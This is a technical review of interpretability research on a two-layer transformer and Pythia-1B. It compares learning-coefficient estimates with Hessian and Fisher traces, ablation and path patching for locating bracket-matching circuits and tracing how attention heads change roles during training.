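Wang and colleagues ran the test on artificial sentences containing brackets. Ablating head 1:5 raises the loss sharply, which confirms that the head matters for these sentences. When the brackets contain a quotation, path patching also raises the loss, and the effect appears at the point in training when Wang and colleagues expected the layer-0 heads to change roles. With unnested brackets, path patching raises the loss during LM4, but the effect is small by the end of LM5.

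This is the best evidence for the circuit, because it comes from an intervention that could have contradicted the hypothesis. The unnested sentences are a useful control. If averaging the layer-0 outputs only harmed performance by giving 1:5 an unusual input that it couldn't handle, the harm should last on both kinds of sentence. Nested sentences may still be more sensitive to such disruption because they are harder. Averaging the outputs of the previous-token heads, which have no special role in the hypothesis, would help to rule this out.

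The test treats the five layer-0 multigram heads as a group, so it does not show that 0:7 is the one that matters. It also covers only one of the six multigram heads in layer 1. The other five may depend on layer 0 in the same way, but path patching has not established that.

It is also unclear what information 1:5 receives. In a text such as `(he said "yes`, the model has to close the quotation before the bracket. A head that detects opening symbols will detect both, so it also needs information about which to close first. The layer-0 heads could supply this by marking the order of the symbols, but they could also help 1:5 recognize a memorized pattern in which a bracket and a quotation mark close together. Tests with deeper nesting and with combinations of brackets that are rare in the training text could distinguish between these possibilities.

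### Composition scores

The last check uses only the network's weights. It computes a composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, to measure how strongly a later head reads from the directions an earlier head writes to. The score combines the earlier head's value–output matrix, which determines what that head writes, with the later head's query–key matrix, which determines where that head attends.

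For K-composition, one multiplies these matrices so that the earlier head's output enters on the key side, where it affects which positions the later head attends to. The score is the size of this product divided by the product of the two matrices' sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, if the later head reads only the first of two coordinates, the score is 1 when the earlier head writes only to the first coordinate and 0 when it writes only to the second.

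Wang and colleagues found that the K-composition scores between multigram heads in the two layers fall during LM2 and begin to rise during LM4. For any one layer-0 multigram head, its scores with the layer-1 multigram heads move closely together, while its scores with the induction heads begin to fall. They call this pattern of coordination the "multigram circuit".

How the scores change over time is more informative than their level. Two randomly oriented matrices in 256 dimensions have an expected score of about 1/√256, or 0.06. The scores of the layer-0 multigram heads stay below about 0.1, never far above chance. The current-token head 0:5 reaches about 0.2. Its composition with the layer-1 multigram heads rises sharply towards the end of LM4 and drops again early in LM5.

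Head 0:5 may therefore be part of the circuit too, at least temporarily. Wang and colleagues suspect that it helps predict brackets, but their path patching did not include it. A high score alone would not confirm this, because it shows that a later head can read an earlier head's output, but not that it uses this information on real text.

The timing is also only approximate. The coefficients under the reference loss start to fall in LM3, but the composition scores only start to rise in LM4. At step 8,500, the boundary between the two stages, head 0:7 is still completing words like "Fitzgerald". The coefficients may give an early sign of the change, or something else may cause the early part of the fall.

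### How much did the coefficients contribute?

The coefficients suggested where and when to look. Ablation showed which patterns the heads predict, and path patching showed that one layer-1 head depends on layer 0. Jesse Hoogland similarly told Filan that signs of information moving between layers can start an investigation, while ablations and composition scores verify that the heads are working together. He added that the team still did not fully understand the model.

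Even the initial clue depended partly on ablation. The group with the larger relative fall contains ten of the sixteen heads, and the five multigram heads among them stood out only because Wang and colleagues already knew what all ten did. The clue also saves little work in a network this small, which has only 64 pairs of a layer-0 head and a layer-1 head, so one could test every pair by path patching. A model with 24 layers of 16 heads has about 70,000 pairs of heads in different layers, and a method that reduced the search to a few heads would be much more valuable there.

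The hypothesis also came partly from the curves. Wang and colleagues say the idea of displacement was their reason for making the measurement, but they saw which coefficients fell before they proposed that the layer-0 multigram heads had changed role. Choosing a hypothesis this way is reasonable if new data then test it, as the path patching did. But the patching used the same trained network, so it cannot show that the coefficients would identify the right heads in another network.

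The three additional training runs would allow a proper test, because Wang and colleagues report no path patching or composition scores for them, and the fall in the multigram heads' coefficients after LM2 doesn't by itself show that the circuit forms. One could use the reference loss to predict which heads will support layer 1, and when, before doing the path patching.

A different experiment could test whether cooperation with the second layer causes the layer-0 heads to lose simple multigrams. The one-layer model has no second layer. If its heads also lose patterns at a similar point in training, displacement by the circuit is not needed to explain why the two-layer model's layer-0 heads lose them.

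Nobody appears to have published a replication of the multigram circuit. The conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper repeats the induction circuit analysis on Pythia-70m, a larger language model. Ji and colleagues later studied a bracket circuit, though in a different network, Pythia-1B.

### An earlier bracket circuit

Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to find a circuit that recognizes nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. But five months before their preprint, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) described a "two-layer bracket circuit in the wild" in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. That work used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

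One of these features is active on tokens inside square brackets, and more strongly in deeper nesting. Opening brackets raise its activity and closing brackets lower it, mostly through a single attention head in each case. In Ge and colleagues' example, a token comes after a closed inner pair but is still inside the outer pair. The opening brackets contribute 314% of the feature's activity at this token, and closing brackets cancel most of the excess. The feature works like a rough counter of open brackets, although nearer brackets affect it more.

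This weakens the claim to be first but doesn't refute it. Ge and colleagues explain how GPT-2 Small represents being inside brackets, while Wang and colleagues study how a network predicts the closing symbol. Counting is enough to match brackets of one kind, but not to determine whether a quotation mark or a round bracket should close first. The network must get that order right in Wang and colleagues' nested sentences.

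## Do the coefficients say more than curvature or ablation?

The coefficients would be less useful if a simpler measure gave the same information, so Wang and colleagues computed several alternatives on the same two-layer network. Some use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to describe the loss's curvature at the trained weights. The others are based on ablation.

### Estimating the Hessian trace

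The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the curvatures along perpendicular directions. Even for a single head the matrix has over a billion entries, so Wang and colleagues used the Hutchinson estimator, which never writes the matrix out:

1. Draw a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Compute the product Hz by automatic differentiation, where H is the Hessian.
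3. Multiply each entry of Hz by the matching entry of z and add up the results.
4. Repeat with new random vectors and take the average.

Each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by the square of +1 or −1, which is always 1. Each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by the product of two independent signs, which averages to zero. For example, all four entries of the Hessian of the loss (u + v)² are 2. The vector (1, 1) gives 8 and (1, −1) gives 0. Their average is 4, which is the trace.

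Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace using 100 samples of text and 50 random vectors. For a single head, they treated the loss as a function of that head's weights alone. Estimating the trace takes about as much compute as estimating the LLC, but it is easier to set up. Using fewer samples or vectors mainly made the trace estimate noisier, whereas the LLC needed careful tuning.

### What the trace shows about stages and heads

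The trace for the whole network changes visibly between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not between LM2 and LM3. After LM4 it keeps rising, while the LLC mostly levels off.

The missing boundary is weak evidence against the trace, because Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries from the LLC curve. This gives the LLC an advantage in any comparison based on those boundaries. LM3 is also the least reliable stage.

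The disagreement after LM4 may come from how the trace and the LLC estimate treat steep directions. If the curvature in one direction rises from 100 to 200, the trace rises by 100. With exact sampling at the settings used here (nβ = 30, γ = 200), that direction's contribution to the LLC estimate would rise only from 0.47 to 0.48. The trace would therefore keep growing if training in LM5 mostly steepened directions that the loss already constrained.

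For individual heads in layer 0, the trace partly separates the functional types:

- The previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, stay on a plateau until their composition scores with the induction heads reach their maximum.
- The multigram heads share a peak around the end of LM2 or LM3, close to a turning point in their composition scores with layer 1.
- The current-token head, 0:5, differs from the rest in the size of its trace, and its plateau ends at about the time its composition scores spike.

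Layer 1 is more ambiguous. Induction head 1:7 has a later peak than the other heads, but the curve for the other induction head, 1:6, could plausibly belong with the multigram heads. When Wang and colleagues clustered the LLC curves, all four algorithms grouped 1:6 with 1:7.

The trace curves are also unstable. The curve for head 1:6 has a second peak that could be a real turning point, the end of a plateau or noise. On GitHub code the curves are much noisier, do not change at most stage boundaries, and seem to add no information beyond the curves for ordinary text. But some earlier runs that used less computation gave cleaner curves, so Wang and colleagues call the results on code inconclusive.

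Part of the instability could come from a few very steep directions. Suppose a network has one direction with curvature 5,000 and 10,000 directions with curvature 0.5. The steep direction then supplies half the trace. If its curvature falls by a fifth, the trace falls by a tenth, but the LLC estimate, which is about 349, changes by less than 0.001.

Tiny ripples in the loss are another possible cause. Adding −0.00001 · cos(1000w) to the loss ½w² changes it by at most 0.00001 but raises the curvature at w = 0 from 1 to 11. The LLC estimate barely changes, because the random draws spread over many ripples and average them out. Wang and colleagues list this resistance to fine-grained noise among the LLC's advantages, though they did not measure how rippled the transformer's loss is.

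They also argue that agreement between the two measures is meaningful because the methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The trace uses second derivatives at one point, while the LLC estimate uses first derivatives at many nearby points. The agreement is therefore a good reason to believe the shared features of the curves are real. It doesn't establish that the LLC contains information beyond curvature, since Ji and colleagues show that the estimate is nearly proportional to the trace when all the curvatures are small relative to the sampling settings.

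### The Fisher trace

Positive and negative curvatures can cancel in the Hessian trace. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which tracks the trace alongside the LLC, gives the example x² − y². Its curvatures are 2 and −2, so the trace is zero although neither direction is flat. The paper therefore treats the trace as a measure of average local curvature, not of flatness in general.

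The Fisher information matrix avoids this problem because none of its curvatures can be negative. It is the average of products of first derivatives of the model's log-probabilities over text the model generates, and on such text it equals the Hessian of the loss. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives this equality from the fact that a model's probabilities sum to one. The second derivative of a log-probability has two parts, and one of them averages to zero over the model's own tokens, so only the products of first derivatives remain.

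The two traces should therefore be similar if the model fits its training data well. Wang and colleagues found that their curves have largely the same shape, but the Fisher trace is noisier. They had to generate new text at every checkpoint, and they used only 30 samples and five random vectors. They estimated the Fisher trace only for the whole network, so the comparison doesn't show how well it separates heads.

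### The Hessian rank as a lower bound

The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature. It is closer to the LLC than the trace is, because it counts directions instead of adding up their curvatures. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses the rank at local minima as a measure of effective dimension.

At a minimum, half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. Wang and colleagues prove this as follows.

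1. Let r be the rank. A theorem called the splitting lemma provides new coordinates near the minimum in which the loss is a quadratic function of r coordinates plus some function of the others.
2. The two parts share no coordinates, so their learning coefficients add.
3. The quadratic part contributes r/2.
4. The other part contributes zero or more, so the LLC is at least r/2.

The Hessian of the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ has rank 1 at the minimum, so the bound is 1/2, but the LLC is 3/4. The quartic direction contributes the other 1/4. The bound is exact when the leftover coordinates don't affect the loss, as for (u + v)², or when there are no leftover coordinates. In the second case the LLC is half the number of parameters, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes.

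The Hessian's rank is hard to estimate because the curvatures of a trained network have no clear gap between zero and non-zero. Wang and colleagues counted the curvatures above a threshold, using a polynomial that approximates a step from 0 to 1. With a fixed threshold of 500, the count somewhat resembles the Hessian trace but barely changes early in training. When they set the threshold to 7% of the largest curvature at each checkpoint, they found no pattern they could interpret.

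They consider both results inconclusive because they cannot tell whether the method measures the rank accurately. The threshold of 500 is far above the curvature of 6.7 at which the LLC estimate counts a direction as half constrained. Small errors in the polynomial could also matter. If its value near zero curvature were 0.001 instead of 0, the network's 3.36 million parameters could add about 3,400 to the count. A large error of this kind might explain why both curves vary so little compared with their height.

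### How strong is the case against the Hessian?

Wang and colleagues' detailed results support a narrower claim than the overview of their appendices, which says that the LLC "consistently outperforms" the Hessian trace, the Fisher trace and the Hessian rank. The LLC gave a clearer picture than the Hessian trace for heads on ordinary text, but results for the Hessian trace on code and for the Hessian rank were inconclusive, and they did not estimate the Fisher trace for individual heads. In their discussion of the Hessian trace, they limit the LLC's advantage to the language model they studied.

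Even the clearest comparison depends on visual judgment, because Wang and colleagues used four clustering algorithms on the LLC curves but report no clustering of the trace curves. Running the same algorithms on the trace curves, then testing both sets of clusters on the three additional training runs, would show how much the LLC improves the separation. Using more random vectors might also make the trace less noisy.

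The trace may also be too weak a baseline. *Flatness After All?* (2025) tested how well several curvature measures predict the gap between performance on training data and on new data in small image classifiers. The trace and the largest curvature were significantly less effective than the log determinant and the soft rank, which both limit the influence of very steep directions. For a quadratic loss, the LLC estimate is half of a soft rank. The estimate's advantage over the trace could therefore come from how it weights curvatures, without any information from higher derivatives. Testing this requires computing the soft rank separately, as Ji and colleagues later did in Pythia-1B.

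### Three ways to ablate a head

Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another text in the same batch of 25. Each ablation's score is the rise in loss it causes.

The choice can matter. For example, suppose a head's output is one number with average m and standard deviation σ, and changing it by δ raises the loss by δ²/2.

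| Replacement | Average rise in loss | m = 0, σ = 1 | m = 3, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (m² + σ²)/2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Mean | σ²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Another text's output | σ² | 1 | 1 |

Zero ablation also removes the constant part of the output, which the rest of the network may rely on even though it carries no information about the text. Mean ablation keeps this part. Resampling does more harm than mean ablation because it adds information about the wrong text.

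In the two-layer network, the three methods give curves with mostly the same shape. The main exception is head 1:3, whose curve peaks between LM2 and LM3 only under zero ablation. A temporarily large average output would produce such a peak, but Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Ablation separates head 0:0 from the other layer-0 multigram heads better than the LLC does. For much of training, its ablation scores are substantially higher than theirs, and the scores only become comparable in LM5. This fits the fact that 0:0 attends to spaces early in training. Wang and colleagues add that the LLC shows better that 0:0 eventually becomes a multigram head. Their own clustering makes this doubtful, because the algorithms grouped the LLC curve of 0:0 with those of the current-token and previous-token heads.

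The LLC distinguishes heads 1:6 and 0:5 better than ablation does. Ablation clearly distinguishes induction head 1:7, whose scores rise in LM4, but 1:6 stands out less from the multigram heads. The ablation scores for 0:5 rise from late in LM2, peak in LM4 and then fall. This pattern is most pronounced under resampling, but the head is still easier to distinguish by its LLC. Wang and colleagues judged resampling the best of the three ablation methods at separating heads overall, but the differences were small enough that they used mean ablation elsewhere in the paper.

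By the end of training, ranking the heads by resampling ablation gives nearly the same order as ranking them by LLC, and both orders are similar to the ranking by Hessian trace. Wang and colleagues give no rank correlation, and differences between the two layers could account for some of the agreement. But if the rankings also agree within layer 1, that complicates the finding that multigram heads with higher LLCs have memorized more sequences, because these heads may simply matter more to the loss. Separating complexity from importance would require a larger network, in which one could compare heads with similar ablation scores but different numbers of memorized sequences.

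### Why constraint and effect can differ

In principle, the LLC and ablation measure different things. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ, trained to θ = 1. Its output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean sθ, where s is a fixed positive number. Moving the weight from 1 to θ changes the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ½s²(θ − 1)². This is quadratic in θ, so the LLC is 1/2 for every s. Ablating the weight by setting θ to zero gives a divergence of s²/2, which can take any positive value depending on s.

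The last column of this table adds the estimate that exact draws would give at nβ = 30 and γ = 200.

| s | Curvature | Effect of setting θ to zero | LLC | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

The estimate depends on the size of the effect and the true coefficient doesn't, so the two can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose head A has 100 weights that each control a separate output with s = 0.1, while head B has one weight with s = 10. The true LLC is 50 for A and 0.5 for B. But the effect of ablation is 0.5 for A and 50 for B, and the estimates are 0.07 and 0.47, which is the same order as ablation gives. The similar final orders in the two-layer network are therefore unsurprising, and they don't show that the true coefficients have the same order.

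Ablation can also miss a constraint. If a head's output depends only on the position in the text, replacing it with its average at that position changes nothing. Changing the head's weights can still alter the output and harm predictions, so its LLC can be positive. Ji and colleagues point out that such a head may matter on richer data, where its output also depends on context. But ablation can show that a head is harmful, because removing it may lower the loss. The LLC cannot show this, since it is never negative at a minimum.

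Wang and colleagues describe the LLC as a kind of ablation in weight space, which measures the harm done by typical small changes to the weights rather than by removing a component's output. In theory, the LLC also counts constraints regardless of their strength, includes directions with no curvature, and connects directly to Bayesian model selection. The estimates on the small transformer capture little of the first two properties, because shallow and quartic directions barely contribute at these sampling settings. Repeating the estimates at larger values of nβ would show whether the ranking of heads diverges from the ranking by ablation.

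For now, the coefficients' practical advantage is in their curves over training, which have clearer turning points than the Hessian traces and distinguish head 1:6 better than ablation does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have clustered the heads confidently from the final coefficients alone. Someone who only wants to rank the heads of a finished network could get nearly the same order from resampling ablation, which uses no gradients and takes much less computation.

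## Does a component's coefficient follow its causal role?

In the two-layer network, ranking the heads by LLC and by ablation gave nearly the same order at the end of training, but that comparison covers only sixteen heads. Ji and colleagues made a much larger comparison on Pythia-1B, which has public checkpoints from throughout training. They asked whether ranking components by the geometry of the loss gives the same order as ranking them by ablation, and whether a component's geometry and its effect on predictions change at the same times.

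Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. A head has about 2.1 million weights and an MLP about 33.6 million. Ji and colleagues used six of the 154 checkpoints to choose their settings and kept the other 148 for the statistics, so they could not tune the method to the results.

### A circuit identified by intervention alone

The task is to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of four types. The closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. A simple algorithm solves this with a stack, adding each opener to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. Researchers therefore know exactly what the stack contains at every position and can look for that information inside the network.

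Pythia-1B predicts the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components without using any geometry:

1. Replace each component's output with zero and measure the drop in the contrast, which is the model's score for the correct closing bracket minus its score for a randomly chosen wrong one.
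2. Starting from an ablated model, restore components one at a time until 80% of the original contrast returns.
3. Assign roles to the components using attention patterns, path patching and probes, which are linear maps that try to read a quantity such as nesting depth from the network's internal vectors.
4. Test the roles on new strings by removing only the directions that carry a particular kind of information.

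| Role | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current bracket | Layer-0 MLP and all eight layer-0 heads |
| Update the stack | MLPs in layers 1 to 5; heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 |
| Read the required bracket type | Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 |
| Turn the type into a closing bracket | Layer-11 MLP |
| Adjust the final prediction | MLPs in layers 13 to 15 |

Eight components update the stack. Removing the directions that represent the stack from these components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the model relies on these components to track the stack.

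The table describes the end of training, but roles move between heads before then. On a version of the task with two bracket types, ablating head 7:4 did the most harm of three layer-7 heads at step 1,000, followed by head 7:5 at step 3,000 and head 7:2 at the end of training. A good geometric measure should reflect these changes.

### Why the weights must stay close

Measuring the geometry requires weight settings near the trained ones, and standard SGLD did not provide them. Ji and colleagues tested it on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, running two chains for each with γ = 100 and nβ = 636. After 160 steps, a typical weight had moved by about three times the typical size of the weights in its matrix. None of the 48 chains ended with the model's predictions intact.

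The noise causes most of this movement. With a step size of 0.00001, 160 steps of noise add up to a standard deviation of √(160 × 0.00001) = 0.04 per weight, which is large for weights this small. The LLC estimates were also negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, because the gradient steps fitted the model to the bracket strings and lowered the loss below its starting value.

A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about a twentieth of their typical size requires a γ of roughly 700,000. At that strength, the loss has almost no influence on the draws, so they would be much the same whatever the network had learned.

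*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the usual aim when choosing γ: that paper looks for a value that lets the draws cover the volume around one minimum without reaching the neighboring ones. Ji and colleagues replace this aim with an explicit region. A setting of the weights is inside the region if

- the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02,
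- the loss changes by at most 0.1,
- accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and
- no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size.

The first three conditions must hold both at the closing brackets and over all positions. They must also hold a quarter of the way and halfway to the new setting.

Ji and colleagues then add random noise to one component's weights, scaled to the typical size of each weight matrix. When the noise is 2.5% of that size, all 256 draws fall inside the region for 99.96% of the component–checkpoint pairs they tested. This share falls to 88.5% at 10% noise and 52% at 20%. As before, their loss is the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* had already proposed this divergence for studying networks far from a minimum of the training loss.

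The SGLD result does not refute the curves for the two-layer network. At Wang and colleagues' settings, the draws for that network spread by about 0.07 in directions that don't affect the loss. Whether this spread destroys a head's function depends on the size of the head's weights, and one could check this by recording the model's predictions along the chains. SGLD estimates are not always accurate for small networks, though. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), SGLD at one fixed setting underestimated known coefficients by 9.7% in a one-layer model and by 75.2% in a five-layer one.

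### Four quantities to compare with ablation

Suppose random noise moves a component's weights by a fraction r of their typical size. When r is small, the average divergence from the original predictions is approximately

r² · A + r⁴ · B.

A is half the sum of the curvatures, so it contains the same information as the Fisher trace, and Ji and colleagues call it that. B, the quartic coefficient, describes how the loss departs from a parabola. Odd powers of r disappear because the noise is equally likely to move the weights in either direction. For a single weight with loss ½u² + u⁴, for example, A is 1/2 and B is 3. The quartic term adds 6% to the average when r = 0.1 and 0.06% when r = 0.01.

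With γ = 1/r², the LLC estimate is nearly proportional to the Fisher trace when nβ/γ is small. When nβ/γ is large, it becomes half the number of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues use nβ/γ = 10⁶ to count these directions, so a direction with a curvature of one millionth adds half as much to the estimate as a fully constrained one.

The last quantity, the output-gain Fisher, measures how sharply the divergence rises when the component's whole output is multiplied by 1 + g and g moves away from zero. Setting g to −1 would be zero ablation, so the gain Fisher is in effect a very gentle ablation. Unlike mean or resampling ablation, it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the output.

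Inside the region, the loss is almost exactly quadratic. At nβ/γ = 10⁴, the quartic part typically makes up only 0.032% of the LLC estimate, so one could compute almost everything in the estimates from the Fisher matrix. This is more direct evidence than the two-layer network provided on whether the LLC measures more than curvature, though it concerns estimates at finite settings and not the true coefficient. The quartic part grows faster with nβ than the rest, so it could still matter closer to the limit.

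The loss departs from the parabola at larger displacements. When the noise was 40% of the typical weight size, the estimate for the layer-2 MLP at step 2,000 was 44% higher than its curvatures alone would give. But at that distance the draws for the MLPs leave the region, so the extra 44% partly reflects damage to the model.

The count also doesn't level off as nβ/γ increases. Each tenfold increase between 10⁴ and 10⁶ multiplies it by about four, and above 10⁶ it grows even faster. The curvatures have no gap between large and negligible ones, so the number of "constrained directions" depends on the chosen cutoff. Components can still be compared at a fixed cutoff, but the count can't be treated as a component's true LLC.

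### Do geometry and effect change together?

For each component, Ji and colleagues measured the changes from one checkpoint to the next in a geometric quantity and in how far zero ablation moves the predictions. They removed the part of these changes that was predictable from the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step, then computed a rank correlation between the two series. This is 1 if larger changes in one series always come with larger changes in the other, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

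The table gives medians over components. "Typical trajectory" pairs each component's geometry with the median ablation curve of all 144 components, and "another component" pairs it with the ablation curve of a randomly chosen component.

| Quantity | Own ablation | Typical trajectory | Another component | 26 circuit components | 118 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
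| Output-gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Count at nβ/γ = 10⁶ | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | – | – | 0.02 | −0.09 |

A component's Fisher trace does follow its causal effect, with a positive correlation for 97% of the components. But the trace matches the model's typical trajectory about as well as the component's own, so much of the 0.51 correlation comes from changes across the whole model.

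The typical trajectory may have an unfair advantage, since a median over 144 curves is less noisy than any one of them. Another component's curve lacks this advantage and gives only 0.26. A component's own ablation curve also does better than the median of these mismatched pairings for 82% of the components. So the trace contains some information about individual components, but a rise in one head's trace is weak evidence that that head has become more important.

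The gain Fisher is far more specific, as expected, because it measures a small version of the same intervention. Accounting for the gain Fisher reduces the correlation between the trace and ablation to 0.07. The trace is informative about a component's effect almost entirely because it reflects how strongly the rest of the network responds to that component's output.

The count is also specific to its component. It follows the effect of ablation among the 118 components outside the circuit but hardly at all among the 26 inside it, where it would be most useful. The difference appears among heads alone (0.48 outside, 0.10 inside) and among MLPs alone (0.26 outside, 0.08 inside), so the circuit's larger share of MLPs doesn't cause it.

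Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that as circuit components grow, their outputs become more influential along directions that the loss already constrains, and the count includes each direction only once. In the one-weight model from the previous section, whose output is sθ, doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the trace, the gain Fisher and the effect of ablation, but at nβ/γ = 10⁶ it raises the count only from 0.49995 to 0.49999.

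The explanation is plausible, but the 0.09 correlation controls for changes in the trace, as do all the others except those in the trace's own row. It therefore means that the count adds little to what the trace already indicates about a circuit component. The count on its own could still be related to ablation. Following the curvature of individual directions from one checkpoint to the next would test the explanation more directly.

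If it is right, it also affects how to interpret the curves in the two-layer network. A head's estimate can rise because its existing patterns affect the loss more, even if the head has learned no new ones. At the settings Wang and colleagues used, many directions are only partly constrained, so steeper curvature raises the estimate. They interpret a rise as newly acquired information, which requires the number of constrained directions to grow as well.

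### How much of the change comes from the component itself?

A component's coefficient can change while its own weights stay the same. Ji and colleagues measured how often this happens by combining neighboring checkpoints. They divided the weights into the component's own, those in earlier layers, and the rest, which are mostly in later layers. Taking each group from either the older or the newer checkpoint gives eight networks. They computed the Fisher trace in all eight and averaged the effect of updating each group over the possible update orders.

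The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in the trace. The earlier layers, which determine the component's input, accounted for 35%, and the later part of the network for 44%. Late in training the traces rise, and the earlier layers typically account for the whole rise, while the components' own weights would have lowered the traces. The shares are approximate because the hybrids combine parts that did not train together, which changed the loss by up to 0.2.

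A component's estimated LLC could fall because a later layer has stopped using its output, even if the component still computes the same function. This is a problem for interpretations that treat the coefficient as a property of the component alone. For example, *A09 — MDL / Singular Learning Theory*, part of an online framework for validating circuits, interprets a low component LLC as consistent with a single clean function.

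The shape of the curves also depends on the unit used to measure changes to the weights. Ji and colleagues use the typical weight size at the end of training for every checkpoint, so a given displacement always means the same change in the weights. In this unit, the Fisher trace of the layer-2 MLP falls from 2.80 at the start of training to 0.51 at the end. With the typical weight size at each checkpoint as the unit, the trace instead rises from 0.13 to 0.51. Both units are reasonable, but whether training seems to have constrained this MLP more or less tightly depends on which one is used.

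### Ranking components in the finished model

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of all 144 components with a method that accepts or rejects each proposed setting of the weights, which avoids the step-size errors of SGLD. On the bracket strings, the rank correlation between a component's LLC and the effect of zero-ablating it was 0.64. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the MLPs alone, so it does not simply reflect a difference between the two types.

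These estimates used nβ/γ = 10, where the LLC estimate is close to a multiple of the Fisher trace, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.997. The 0.64 is therefore good evidence that curvature and ablation agree, but it provides no separate support for the LLC.

The agreement mostly disappears on brackets in natural text, where the correlation is 0.16 overall and −0.18 among heads. This result is tentative because the sample contains only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and because Ji and colleagues identified the circuit on artificial strings, not natural text.

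The severity of zero ablation doesn't explain the disagreement. Reducing each component's output by only 1% still gave a correlation of just 0.19 on natural text. Ablation moves a component's output in one particular direction, while the LLC averages over changes to all of its weights. A component may therefore be very sensitive to some weight changes but barely affected by a reduction in its output.

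The correlations also depend on the choice of unit, so 0.16 is not a fixed measure of how well geometry agrees with ablation on natural text. When Ji and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of noise in proportion to each matrix, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. But these higher correlations don't justify the new unit, because it would be circular to choose a unit for its agreement with ablation and then cite that agreement as evidence. Someone would have to fix the unit first and then test it on a different model or task.

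### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight heads in layer 0 are a hard case for any measure of one component at a time, because for much of training the other heads compensate when one is missing. The table shows how much zero ablation lowers the contrast and the LLC estimates on the bracket strings.

| Training step | Drop when all eight are ablated | Sum of drops when each is ablated alone | Joint LLC estimate | Sum of separate LLC estimates |
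|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 | 4.14 |

At step 32,000, removing the whole group does great harm, but the effects of removing each head on its own add up to almost nothing. By the end of training, these individual effects account for most of the harm.

Ji and colleagues added up the Fisher traces of the eight heads. Changes in this sum correlate with changes in the summed effects of ablating each head alone (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of ablating all eight at once (0.03). Adding up measurements of single heads therefore misses their joint effect.

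The gap between 0.71 and 0.03 is exaggerated, however, because the two correlations use different measures of harm. The first uses the divergence between the original and ablated predictions, and the second uses the drop in the contrast. When both use the contrast, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their 95% intervals (0.06 to 0.40 and −0.15 to 0.20) overlap. The conclusion is still probably right, since summed single ablations also miss the group's effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from the first pair of correlations.

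Estimating one LLC for the whole group does not obviously help. Between steps 32,000 and 143,000, the joint estimate more than doubles, while the harm from removing the group falls by almost half. At the end of training, the joint estimate is 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, as the inequality for quadratic losses predicts. But this gap does not measure how well the heads can replace one another, because it is only about 2% at step 32,000, when ablation shows they are most able to do so.

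The gaps are small partly because nβ/γ is only 10. A larger value would show more of the overlap between the heads' constraints, though that overlap still might not match the redundancy measured by ablation.

A geometric estimate did show this group to be important in one case. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by an SGLD estimate at the final checkpoint, all eight layer-0 heads were in the top 23. Replacing the heads' outputs with their average at each position would have made them look unimportant on these strings, since it lowers the contrast by only 0.14, compared with 1.78 for zero ablation. The heads mostly add a contribution that depends on position and not on the particular brackets. On natural text, where context matters more, averaging lowers the contrast by 1.69.

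They also measured how much changing the output of one component alters the effect of changing another. This measure correlates only weakly with the part of a joint ablation's effect that single ablations and first derivatives of the predictions cannot explain. The median correlation is between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for control pairs.

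### SGLD estimates for components, layers and the full model

Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on every component, every complete layer and the full model, at all 154 checkpoints and on two versions of the bracket task, producing 49,588 estimates. They treat these estimates as responses to large disturbances rather than local measurements, because the chains leave the region.

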